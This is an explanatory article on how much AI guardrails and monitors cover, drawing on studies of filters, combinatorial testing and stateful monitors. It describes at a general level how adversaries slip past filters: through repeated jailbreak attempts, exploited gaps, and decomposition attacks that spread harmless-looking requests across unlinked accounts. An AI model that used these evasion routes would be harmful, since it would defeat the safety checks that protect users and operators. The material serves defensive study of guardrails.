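# How much do AI guardrails cover, and why is it hard to know in advance?

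## What is a guardrail, and what does it mean to cover a case?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and may block them, change them or let them pass. Companies that build chatbots and software agents on language models use guardrails to keep those systems from giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data or taking unauthorized actions. Safety training serves the same purposes by changing the model itself. Because a guardrail doesn't change the model, a company can add one to a model that it did not train and cannot alter.

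It is hard to know before release how much harm a set of guardrails will stop. Whether a check works can depend on what the user asked earlier, which reply the model happened to produce, and what other software does with that reply. These factors combine into far more cases than anyone can test one by one.

### One request, step by step

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same request can therefore produce different replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a model that looks safe in tests often gives harmful replies on rare occasions, and that these would appear once large numbers of people used the model.

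An online shop might use an AI assistant to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. *τ-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on a very similar shop. Its retail policy requires the assistant to verify the customer's identity, handle only that customer's orders and get an explicit yes before it cancels or changes anything. *τ-Voice* (2026) uses a version of the same policy for voice agents.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the €40 back. The message first reaches an input filter, a guardrail that checks what goes into the model. The filter may be a list of forbidden phrases, or a classifier that returns a probability that the message is harmful. If that probability is below a threshold the shop has chosen, the message goes to the language model, along with the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation and the order record. The model then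 produces a sentence for the customer and a tool call, a structured request to other software, in this case to pay €40 to the customer's card. An output filter, a guardrail that checks what comes out of the model, checks both. It might block a tool call to refund more than the order's price.

Output that passes the filter goes to a downstream component, which is anything that receives the model's output and acts on it, such as the payment system, the customer's browser, a database, another model, or an employee. Money leaves the shop only when one of these components acts on the output, so an output can still cause a loss after passing the filter.

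*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, such as a model's input or output, and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce the risks in them. The paper reviews three open-source toolkits of the time. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model, sorts inputs and outputs into categories the user specifies. Nvidia's NeMo compares a prompt with stored examples and steers the conversation along scripted paths. Guardrails AI checks an output against a written specification and prompts the model to try again if it finds an error.

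Large providers now offer such checks as standard products. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon sells a configurable filter, OpenAI runs a free moderation service that developers can call before or after the model, and Google lets customers choose one of five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm. Guardrails have also expanded from checking text to checking actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes output guardrails that check tool calls as well as replies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes a guard, which examines an output before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which observes a running program's actions and can stop it. Both are guardrails as defined above.

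### Cases, gaps and false blocks

A case is one combination of input history, sampled output and downstream context. Even if every word of the conversation is the same, the kettle refund is a different case depending on whether the payment system checks for an earlier refund on the same order. That check blocks a repeated request, which would otherwise make the shop pay twice.

A person, a program or a model has to judge which cases end in harm. Errors in these judgments carry over into every figure calculated from them.

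Coverage is the share of harmful cases that the guardrails stop. A gap is a set of harmful cases that no guardrail stops. If the shop's output filter compares amounts but ignores currencies, it will allow a refund of 4,000 euros on an order of 4,000 yen, and all such cases form a gap.

A guardrail can also stop a harmless case, which is a false block. Coverage doesn't count false blocks, so a filter that stopped every message would have perfect coverage, even though the shop couldn't serve any customers. A guardrail can also have few false blocks but low coverage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models. The versions of Llama Guard passed 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of harmful ones.

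Test coverage is a different quantity, despite the similar name. It is the share of a defined set of cases, features or combinations that a test suite has exercised. If the shop writes down 500 harmful cases and tests the guardrails on all of them, its test coverage of that list is 100%, even if the guardrails fail on half.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) uses "coverage" in another sense, to mean the routes to action on which a control can inspect anything at all. It lists 15 routes by which an agent can affect the world, from ordinary tool calls to background processes that keep running after the call that started them. Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 test actions on real agent software. In a set-up with permission checks inside the agent software and a gateway in front of its tools, every tool call was checked, but the other eight actions took effect without a check. Similarly,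 a filter on the shop's refund tool does not check what the assistant writes to the order database by another route. In the paper, "checked" means only that an action reached a control, and the control's decision may still have been wrong.

### Three readings of coverage

A percentage for coverage means little until someone states which cases it counts and how much each one weighs. Let s(c) be 1 if some guardrail stops the harmful case c, and 0 if none does. Three quantities then go by the same name:

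- Listed coverage is the average of s(c) over a fixed list of harmful cases.
- Use-weighted coverage is the sum of p(c) × s(c), where p(c) is the share of all harmful cases in actual use that case c makes up.
- Worst-case coverage is the smallest s(c) among the cases that an adversary can find.

An example with invented numbers for the shop shows how much they can differ. The shop keeps a list of 50 harmful cases and, unusually, knows how often each kind occurs.

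| Kind of harmful request | Cases on the list | Occurrences per month | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on another customer's order | 30 | 700 | all |
| Second refund on the same order | 19 | 299 | all |
| Refund in the wrong currency | 1 | 1 | none |

Listed coverage is 49 out of 50, or 98%. Use-weighted coverage is 999 out of 1,000, or 99.9%. Worst-case coverage is zero, because a person who discovers the currency error gets the money every time. If that person sends the request another 1,000 times in the following month, the guardrails stop 999 harmful requests out of 2,000, and use-weighted coverage drops to just under 50%. It drops because the pattern of use has changed, even though the guardrails and the list are the same, and an adversary profits from changing that pattern.

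Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use. Suppose an adversary is behind a given use of the system with probability α, gets a forbidden output past the guardrail with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ on each success. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the average error is under ordinary use. With one adversarial conversation in a thousand, a success rate of one half, and a loss of €40, the expected loss is at least two cents per conversation, or €2,000 a month for a shop that handles 100,000 conversations a month. For policies that no guardrail can enforce exactly, they recommend that rules include a tolerated error rate, along with the assumed distribution of use and the assumed adversary.

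This also explains how people who know the same facts can describe the same filter very differently and both be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls content filters a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, but calls such safeguards imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them. The programmer Simon Willison, who is considering only deliberate attackers, writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

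An adversary can rarely choose a case outright, because the model samples its output, but the adversary can try again. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed figures developers had published for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate of attacks using specially designed inputs had been falling slowly, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

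### A pipeline with numbers: the Jev study

Jev is a decision model that TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) explains that such a model answers a typed question about a passage, such as a yes-or-no question, with a calibrated probability, and generates no text. Calibrated means that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) gives a customer-support example similar to the shop's, in which Jev estimates how likely it is that the customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary program code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

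*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev as a guardrail for a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by running 970 prompts through three setups. The harmful prompts came from two published collections, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest. The other 250, also from XSTest, were safe prompts meant to catch filters that refuse too much, such as "What is suicide?". The first setup was the model alone. The second added an input filter that blocked any prompt Jev scored at 0.5 or higher for harmfulness. The third blocked outright only prompts that scored 0.9 or higher. For scores from 0.3 up to 0.9, it let the model answer and then used Jev to judge the answer.

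| Arrangement | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | Harmful XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| Input filter | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Input filter with selective output review | 3 | 37 | 10 |

The input filter cut the number of harmful prompts that got an answer from 527 to 17 of 720, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 3 to 27 of 250. The third arrangement, which combined looser input thresholds with output review, answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 safe ones. The looser thresholds account for all of the increase in harmful answers and the drop in refusals compared with the plain input filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari calculated that the same thresholds without output review would have led to 47 harmful prompts answered and 4 safe ones refused, so adding review reduced harmful answers and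 increased refusals. When they raised the plain input filter's threshold to 0.765, it refused the same 4.0% of safe prompts as the third arrangement and answered fewer harmful ones, 4.6% compared with 5.6%.

This is good evidence of listed coverage. All three arrangements used the same stored replies, so the filter accounts for the whole difference. The input filter stopped 510 of the 527 harmful prompts that the bare model answered, or 97%. The rate was about 99% on AdvBench and 92% on XSTest, and the pooled figure is closer to the first because AdvBench supplied 520 prompts and XSTest 200. That ratio was not based on real customer use.

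The balance between harmful and safe prompts is just as artificial. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas most of a shop's customers ask about parcels. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) warns that any score combining missed harms with false blocks assumes some base rate of unsafe items, so a cautious filter scores better when most test items are unsafe and a permissive one scores better when most are safe. The 10.8% refusal rate also does not predict how often the shop's filter would refuse safe prompts, because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to provoke false blocks. Even within the same collections, thresholds that kept refusals of safe prompts within 10% on one part of the data produced a rate of 14.0% on the part that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had held back.

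"Answered" is also a looser category than "harmful". A program counted a reply as an answer if it was not empty and contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. When one of the researchers read 40 of the bare model's answers to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful and six were safe. The study also tested only a small part of each case. It used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each prompt had a single reply. The prompts had no earlier conversation, and no downstream component acted on the result.

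The study did not measure worst-case coverage, because the prompts were fixed and nobody adapted them to Jev. Other tests suggest that the difference between measured and worst-case coverage can be large. The guardrail model with the best overall score in Young's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts that Young wrote. Young suspects that the published prompts had leaked into the guardrails' training data. The new prompts also used different and subtler framings, so some of the drop may come from their difficulty rather than their novelty. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two groups.

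Cognetti and Krishnamachari cite *Same Attack, Different Judge*, a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that tested Jev under adversarial manipulation and reported strong performance in input moderation. Subramanian instead tested Jev on comparing competing answers to a question, and its probabilities were the best calibrated of all the judges in the test. But when Subramanian altered the wrong answer to sway the verdict, 23.3% of Jev's correct decisions flipped, compared with less than 5% for five of the other decision models.

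## How many combinations are there, and can a small set of tests stand in for them?

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested their guardrail on 970 prompts, none of which had an earlier conversation. That is a small part of all possible cases. If the shop describes each customer message by ten features, such as language, length, tone and type of request, and each feature (software testers call it a factor) has four possible values, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 12 days.

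A conversation of five such messages has 50 factors, which give 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Even this count is too low, because two messages with the same ten values can use different words, and the replies and the state of the payment system can also vary for each conversation.

Testers of ordinary software have long faced the same problem. They use combinatorial testing, which runs a small set of tests that together cover every combination of a few factors at a time. This works if failures depend on only a few factors.

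### Covering every pair

The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values in all. Each message has a value for every factor, so it covers 45 of the 720. In principle, 16 messages could cover them all.

A test suite has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. A table of tests that achieves this is a covering array, with one row per test and one column per factor. A small one for the shop, with four factors of two values each, looks like this:

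| Test | Language | Photo | Order | Earlier refund request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | none | recent | no |
| 2 | English | attached | old | yes |
| 3 | French | none | old | yes |
| 4 | French | attached | recent | yes |
| 5 | French | attached | old | no |

You can build the set by hand, starting with the four combinations of language and photo as tests 1 to 4. The order is old in tests 2 and 3 and recent in tests 1 and 4, so any two of the first three columns contain all four combinations of their values. The last column, for an earlier request, is "no" in test 1 and "yes" in tests 2 to 4. This leaves three pairs missing: no earlier request together with French, with a photo, and with an old order. Test 5 supplies all three. These five tests cover all 24 pairs of values, while testing every full combination would take 16 tests.

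The array is not guaranteed to test every combination of three factors. If the shop's filter fails only on messages in English, without a photo, about an old order, all five tests pass.

The same kind of construction works for the ten factors with four values. Sixteen tests can cover every pair of values among five such factors. If factors 6 to 10 copy the values of factors 1 to 5 in those tests, the only pairs missing are those in which a factor and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover these pairs, each giving the first five factors one value and the last five another. That makes 28 tests in place of 1,048,576. The minimum is not much lower, because seven factors with four values already need 21 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

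Larger t costs more:

| t | Combinations of values to cover | Covered by one test | Tests needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The minimum in the last column is v^t, where v is the number of values per factor. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that real arrays need up to two or three times as many tests. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008), from NIST, the US standards agency, covers 4-way arrays of factors with six values each. Ten factors take 3,713 tests and 140 take 13,390, although 140 such factors have about 10^109 combinations.

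For most sizes, nobody knows the smallest array, so NIST publishes upper bounds. In real systems, some values also cannot occur together. *SeqTG* (2026) notes that finding the smallest array under such constraints is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every instance. Its method splits the problem into a series of small optimisation problems and produced the most compact suite, or tied for it, in 99% of heavily constrained instances. Testers can also use a somewhat larger array, which gives the same guarantee but takes a little longer to run.

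### The interaction rule

If no failure depends on more than t factors, then a t-way covering array will trigger every failure that the full set of combinations would. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo looked for the value of t in records of real failures by counting how many conditions each failure required. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

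An earlier review covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the 109 recalls with enough detail to count conditions, 97% involved flaws that testing all pairs of conditions could detect, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) estimated that testing all four-way combinations would detect more than 95% of the errors in that software. The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern.

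NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST describes 4-way to 6-way testing as "effectively exhaustive" but says it is not guaranteed to find every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, updated in June 2025, reports that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors since the original studies.

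The evidence is good for the software it came from, but none of these studies examined a language model. The medical review also had to leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports lacked detail. Failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce and describe, so they may be more common among the omitted recalls. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of the six studies used errors that researchers had planted.

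The rule probably holds because of how people write programs. A programmer writes a condition such as "if the order is old and the amount is above €100", and a mistake in that line depends on two factors. A language model has no such lines and computes each token from the whole text before it.

### Adding the order of events

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their conclusion to software whose variables take a few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A shop assistant that remembers the conversation does not meet the second condition. NIST has since extended the method to sequences of events.

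Suppose a customer can do six things in any order: track a parcel, change an address, add a card, cancel an item, report damage and ask for a refund. There are 720 possible orders. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* lists ten sequences of six events that together contain any three of the events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For ten events, which have 3,628,800 orders, 14 sequences are enough. NIST allows gaps because, in the failure reports it examined, failures that depended on order generally required only that one event happen at some point before another, not immediately before it.

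Each event occurs exactly once in these sequences, but a customer can ask for a refund three times. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) therefore allows combinations of values to repeat. One of its examples is a file system with an error that appears only when a program tries to write at the end of a file that is already full. Six tests that cover every pair of values miss the error in their original order but expose it when the third and fourth are swapped.

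They prove that a series of tests contains every ordered series of s combinations of t values if and only if it contains s complete t-way covering arrays one after another. With the 28-test array, five arrays in a row make 140 messages, which contain all of the roughly 1.9 × 10^14 ordered series of five pairs of values.

So few messages are enough only because other messages may come between the ones being tested. A language model takes in the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply, so a series of requests that adds up to harm in five messages may have a different effect when it is spread over 140. To test five-message conversations as customers would have them, the shop would treat all 50 features as separate factors and start a new conversation for each test. Since arrays grow slowly with the number of factors, 4-way coverage would probably take a few thousand conversations at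 most. That is feasible, but the interaction rule may not hold for language models. It requires a finite list of factors, behaviour that repeats when the input repeats, and failures that depend on few factors.

### Is there a finite list of factors?

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) builds safety tests from a grid of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which give 420 combinations. A language model wrote three prompts for each combination, 1,260 in total, and another model judged the replies. A pairwise array would need at least 84 tests, one for each pair of category and style, and the tool offers that option for larger grids.

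Ugarte and colleagues ran three versions of the prompts on seven models. The versions differed in how the prompt-writing model worked. The seven models were all from 2024 or earlier and had no separate filter. For comparison, the researchers also ran 1,260 prompts from an existing collection. On five of the models, at least two of the three versions led to more than twice as many unsafe replies as the collection did. On the other two models, the best version led to 22% more unsafe replies for Llama 3 and 31% more for Vicuna.

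All three versions filled the same 420 cells with the same number of prompts, so each covered 100% of the grid. Yet unsafe replies from Llama 2 rose from 21 to 54 when the prompt-writing model could also look up recent news, and those from Mistral rose from 267 to 368 when the prompt-writing model received examples of the styles and techniques. So prompts in the same cell can produce different results.

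This undermines an assumption that combinatorial testing relies on when a factor has too many values to test them all. Testers group the values into classes and assume that if the software handles one value correctly, it handles the rest of the class correctly. That is often reasonable for refund amounts between €10 and €100, but much less so for all the sentences someone could write about fraud in a formal style.

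The meaning of "every pair" also depends on how the tester divides an input into factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with each change made at four strengths. That makes 20 versions of the image and 20 of the question. If the image version and the question version are the two factors, pairwise coverage takes all 400 combinations. If the kind of change and its strength count as separate factors, there are four factors, and the tester can truthfully report the same complete pairwise coverage after only 25 tests.

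The guarantee covers only the factors on the list. The shop's list might include tone and language but leave out the text inside an attached photo, and no covering array would reveal the omission.

### Does the same input give the same result?

In a covering array, a given combination may appear in only one test. One test is enough if the software always responds to the same input in the same way. But a language model that samples its output may pass the test once and fail it the next time, so a combination can be counted as covered even though it can still cause a failure.

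Wan and Wang reduced this problem by using greedy decoding, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did. They then reran the tests that Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL had failed, and about 90% failed again. Among matched tests that had passed, 0.27% and 0.64% failed on the second run. These results are stable enough for their comparison of test suites, but most deployed assistants sample their replies, so their results vary more.

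The judge also makes errors. Ugarte and colleagues checked possible judges on 353 safe and 353 unsafe replies, with 20 runs each. The best, GPT-3.5, labelled about 32 of the unsafe replies safe, or 9%, and about nine of the safe replies unsafe. Llama Guard labelled 226 of the 353 unsafe replies safe. If a judge misses 9% of unsafe replies, a suite that tests each combination once will record about one in eleven failures as a pass, even if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

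Repeating every test would help with both problems, but it multiplies the number of model calls. Running a 4-way suite of 3,713 tests ten times takes 37,130 calls, and ten runs of a test would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

### Do failures depend on few factors?

M3-Test gives the most direct evidence, because Wan and Wang ran every combination and could see what a smaller set of tests would have missed. Each of 1,500 questions had one unaltered version, 20 with only the image altered, 20 with only the text altered, and 400 with both altered. Four small open models gave 2.6 million answers in all. The tests concern wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but guardrails raise the same question of how many requests can still fail after a set of tests passes.

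Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the unaltered version and in all 40 versions with a single alteration. It failed on 155 of them, or 29%, in at least one of the 400 combined versions. The share for Qwen3-VL was 26%. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "Black", when the image was slightly blurred and when the question had a few confused characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made together.

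The average failure rate hides this almost completely, so it offers little reassurance to a customer who asks one of the 155 affected questions. Only 0.5% of the combined tests of those 540 questions failed, because an affected question failed in about seven of its 400 versions.

Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures. Wan and Wang found that, among questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum strengths, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL still failed another test. Each strength was a separate alteration rather than an extension of the weaker one, so a question could pass the most severe version and fail a milder one.

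On a narrow reading, these results agree with the interaction rule. The failures involve at most four factors (two kinds of change and two strengths), which is within the rule's limit of six. But 4-way coverage of four factors means testing every combination, so using the rule doesn't reduce the number of tests here. Which combinations cause a failure also depends on the image and the question, and there is no finite list of those to test. A 4-way array could therefore include every combination of changes and still miss a failure because it tried them on the wrong question.

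In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict the results of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. Their main experiment used three kinds of change, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths. This gives 6^3 = 216 tests: one with no changes, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. They ran the 91 tests with at most two changes and trained a statistical model on the results to predict the other 125.

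If changes act independently, their effects can be multiplied, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another should be right 72% of the time under both. Real changes often interact, and the statistical model estimates these interactions from the tests with two changes. Across five classification tasks, including some predictions for four changes at once, the error in estimated average accuracy was below 7%, and the method cut the number of model runs by 60 to 80%. Among tests that combined three fairly strong changes and were not used to fit the statistical model, Arif and colleagues found a largest error of 11 percentage points.

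This is evidence that pairs of factors account for most of the change in average accuracy. But four of the five tasks used images, and the only language task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. A shop could use such predictions to find conditions under which a filter gets much worse, such as misspelled French, but not to find a gap that affects one message in a thousand, because that gap would change the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

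### Looking for failures instead of covering combinations

A tester can also give up on even coverage and use each result to choose the next test. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) does this with an evolutionary search. The program starts with 20 random combinations of features, has a language model turn each into a message, and scores the replies. It then mixes and alters the combinations that came closest to failure, and repeats this until time runs out. Most of the team works at BMW, and besides safety they tested two assistants that recommend places to drivers. The safety list had eight features, which gave 5,600 possible combinations, and the navigation list had 13, which gave 11,664,000.

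In the safety tests, each method had two hours per model. On all six models, the search found more failures than random testing, ASTRAL or a suite based on 4-way combinations. Its failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative, and ranged from 27% of tests on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. In the navigation tests, its failure rate was 2.5 times that of the best alternative.

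More failures do not always mean more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and measured what share of the clusters each method had reached:

| Model | Search | 4-way suite | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% |
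| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |

On four of the six models, the search found more failures but fewer kinds of failure. A shop that wants to close gaps needs to find the different kinds, because a hundred variants of one failure may have a single cause. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarest, the search found slightly more failures and slightly more kinds.

The 4-way suite was never more than two percentage points away from random testing in this table, but this is only weak evidence against the interaction rule. Each run had about 1,000 tests, and that many random draws from 5,600 combinations already include nearly every pair of values and many larger combinations. Covering arrays are most useful when failures are rare and the number of combinations is huge, and neither was true in these safety tests.

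Wan and Wang compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question, and here the structured suite did beat random choice. The figures are shares of the affected questions that each method found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

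The covering array figures are averages over 64 arrays, and even the best array found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first did. The last method worked best because different models tend to fail on the same combinations of changes. A company that replaces its model can therefore use old test results to decide what to test first. This should help it find guardrail failures that resemble earlier ones, but there is no particular reason to expect it to reveal new kinds.

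Even with the best order, 7.5% of the questions that passed all 25 tests for Qwen2.5-VL, and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL, failed elsewhere among the 400 combinations. Wan and Wang could calculate those figures only because they had already run all 400 combinations, and no one could run 10^30 conversations.

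## How can a sequence of permitted requests add up to harm?

The tests in the previous section looked for a single wrong or unsafe reply, but replies that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a forbidden task needs three pieces of information, A, B and C, and each also has ordinary uses. A person who asks for all three, perhaps on different days or from different accounts, can combine the answers. A filter that judges each request separately will correctly allow each one.

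A more accurate filter would not help. If 1,000 people ask for A in a month and one of them is collecting pieces for the forbidden task, a filter that blocks A wrongly blocks 999 people to stop one. All 1,000 may use the same words, so the request alone cannot identify that person. The difference is in what the person asked before and what they do with the answers.

Permitted answers that become harmful when combined are a different problem from a long conversation in which the model eventually gives a harmful reply, because an output filter can still catch that reply. This section covers combined answers first.

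### Measuring what the answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much closer a set of answers brings someone to a forbidden one. Let p be the probability that the person gives to the forbidden answer beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. With natural logarithms, multiplying by p′, the probability after the rise, gives a leakage of 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second. Because the model samples its replies, the full measure averages over the replies it might give. Growing confidence in a wrong answer does not count as leakage.

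Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked every input and output. A small language model played the attacker, and each attempt typically took six exchanges. The model extracted more information by combining permitted answers than by a conventional attack that tries to force out the forbidden answer. This held in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In one comparison, average leakage was 0.95 when combining permitted answers and 0.43 with the conventional attack. Combining permitted answers also raised fewer flags, 0.34 per attempt compared with 1.15.

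If a guardrail keeps the expected leakage of each exchange below ε, the leakage over k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the person's starting beliefs. To guarantee that the total stays within a budget E, the guardrail must then hold each exchange to E/k.

One mechanism that does this returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest leakage any single exchange could cause, capped at 1. If that largest leakage and the total budget are both 1, the mechanism must answer one request in ten to cover ten exchanges, and one in a hundred to cover 100. An empty reply is useless to a harmless user, so the expected usefulness falls by the same factor.

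Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every mechanism with such a guarantee is limited in how useful it can be. A harmless user whose question is closely tied to a forbidden one can learn little more than ε, unless the reply points towards a permissible answer. A user with an unrelated question may lose much less.

Researchers have compared the problem to data privacy. Removing names from a dataset did not protect people, because a combination of other attributes could still identify them. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds noise to answers and limits how much any one person's data can affect them. The comparison is imperfect because a privacy guarantee protects a record that already exists, while a leakage guarantee requires someone to list the forbidden questions and answers and to assume what the adversary already believes. The leakage guarantee also depends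 on the largest leakage over every possible input, and no test can try them all. The bound explains why protection reduces usefulness more as requests accumulate, but a company could not easily use it to calculate how much its guardrails cover.

### When a monitor with memory works

A stateful monitor is a guardrail that evaluates a request together with earlier requests it classifies as related. If it groups all of one person's requests correctly, it can record the pieces that person has received and block the last missing one.

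In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for coding agents. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. Once a cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the current one. Most requests never reach this step, so the delay for about 99% of traffic stays close to that of the ordinary monitor.

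Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks, each spread over several accounts, into recordings of ordinary agent work:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better than the ordinary monitor at both levels of harmless traffic, but it caught fewer attacks at the higher level. With looser thresholds, it caught 85.0% of attacks at that level while blocking 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to block 9.01% to catch as many. Even a false-block rate of 1.47% means about 400 blocked conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless ones. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests, including a late one.

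Brown and colleagues write that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem. It works only when the parts of an attack leave repeated, related evidence. The harmless traffic came from people doing other work. Probably few of them wanted the same pieces as the attackers, so similarity between requests was a useful sign of an attack.

### Requests that nobody can link

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where that sign is missing. In its model, harmless users ask for the same pieces as the attacker, and the service cannot always tell which requests come from the same person.

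Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C. They may belong to three strangers or to one person. The service's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor makes the same decisions. A better classifier would not change this, and neither would reading the model's replies, because the records don't show whether one person is behind all three accounts.

The monitor therefore can't reliably stop the attack without also blocking harmless users. Suppose the attacker asks for A once, nine harmless users also ask for it, and the monitor can't tell the ten requests apart. If it blocks one at random, it has a one in ten chance of stopping the attacker and otherwise blocks a harmless user. If it blocks all ten, it certainly stops the attacker but also blocks nine harmless users. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of stopping the attacker adds 0.9 false blocks on average, however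 the monitor chooses which requests to block.

The monitor does best to block whichever necessary piece the fewest harmless users want. Let D be the number of harmless requests for that piece, added up over all the forbidden tasks. If an attacker gets one attempt at each piece and the monitor may make B false blocks on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

1 − B/D

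or zero if B is at least D. This holds even for an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request provides and has unlimited computing power.

Sun and colleagues calculated these quantities for 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, together with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. D was 1,998, so full protection meant blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. If false blocks are limited to 1% of the harmless requests, or about 114, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94%.

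The trade-off improves if harmless users are recognisable. When all harmless requests for a piece came from a stable, familiar group and the attacker's came from a new one, a monitor could block the new group. Full protection then required blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests, compared with 17.5% when every harmless user was also new. The pieces and tasks were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how harmless users were grouped.

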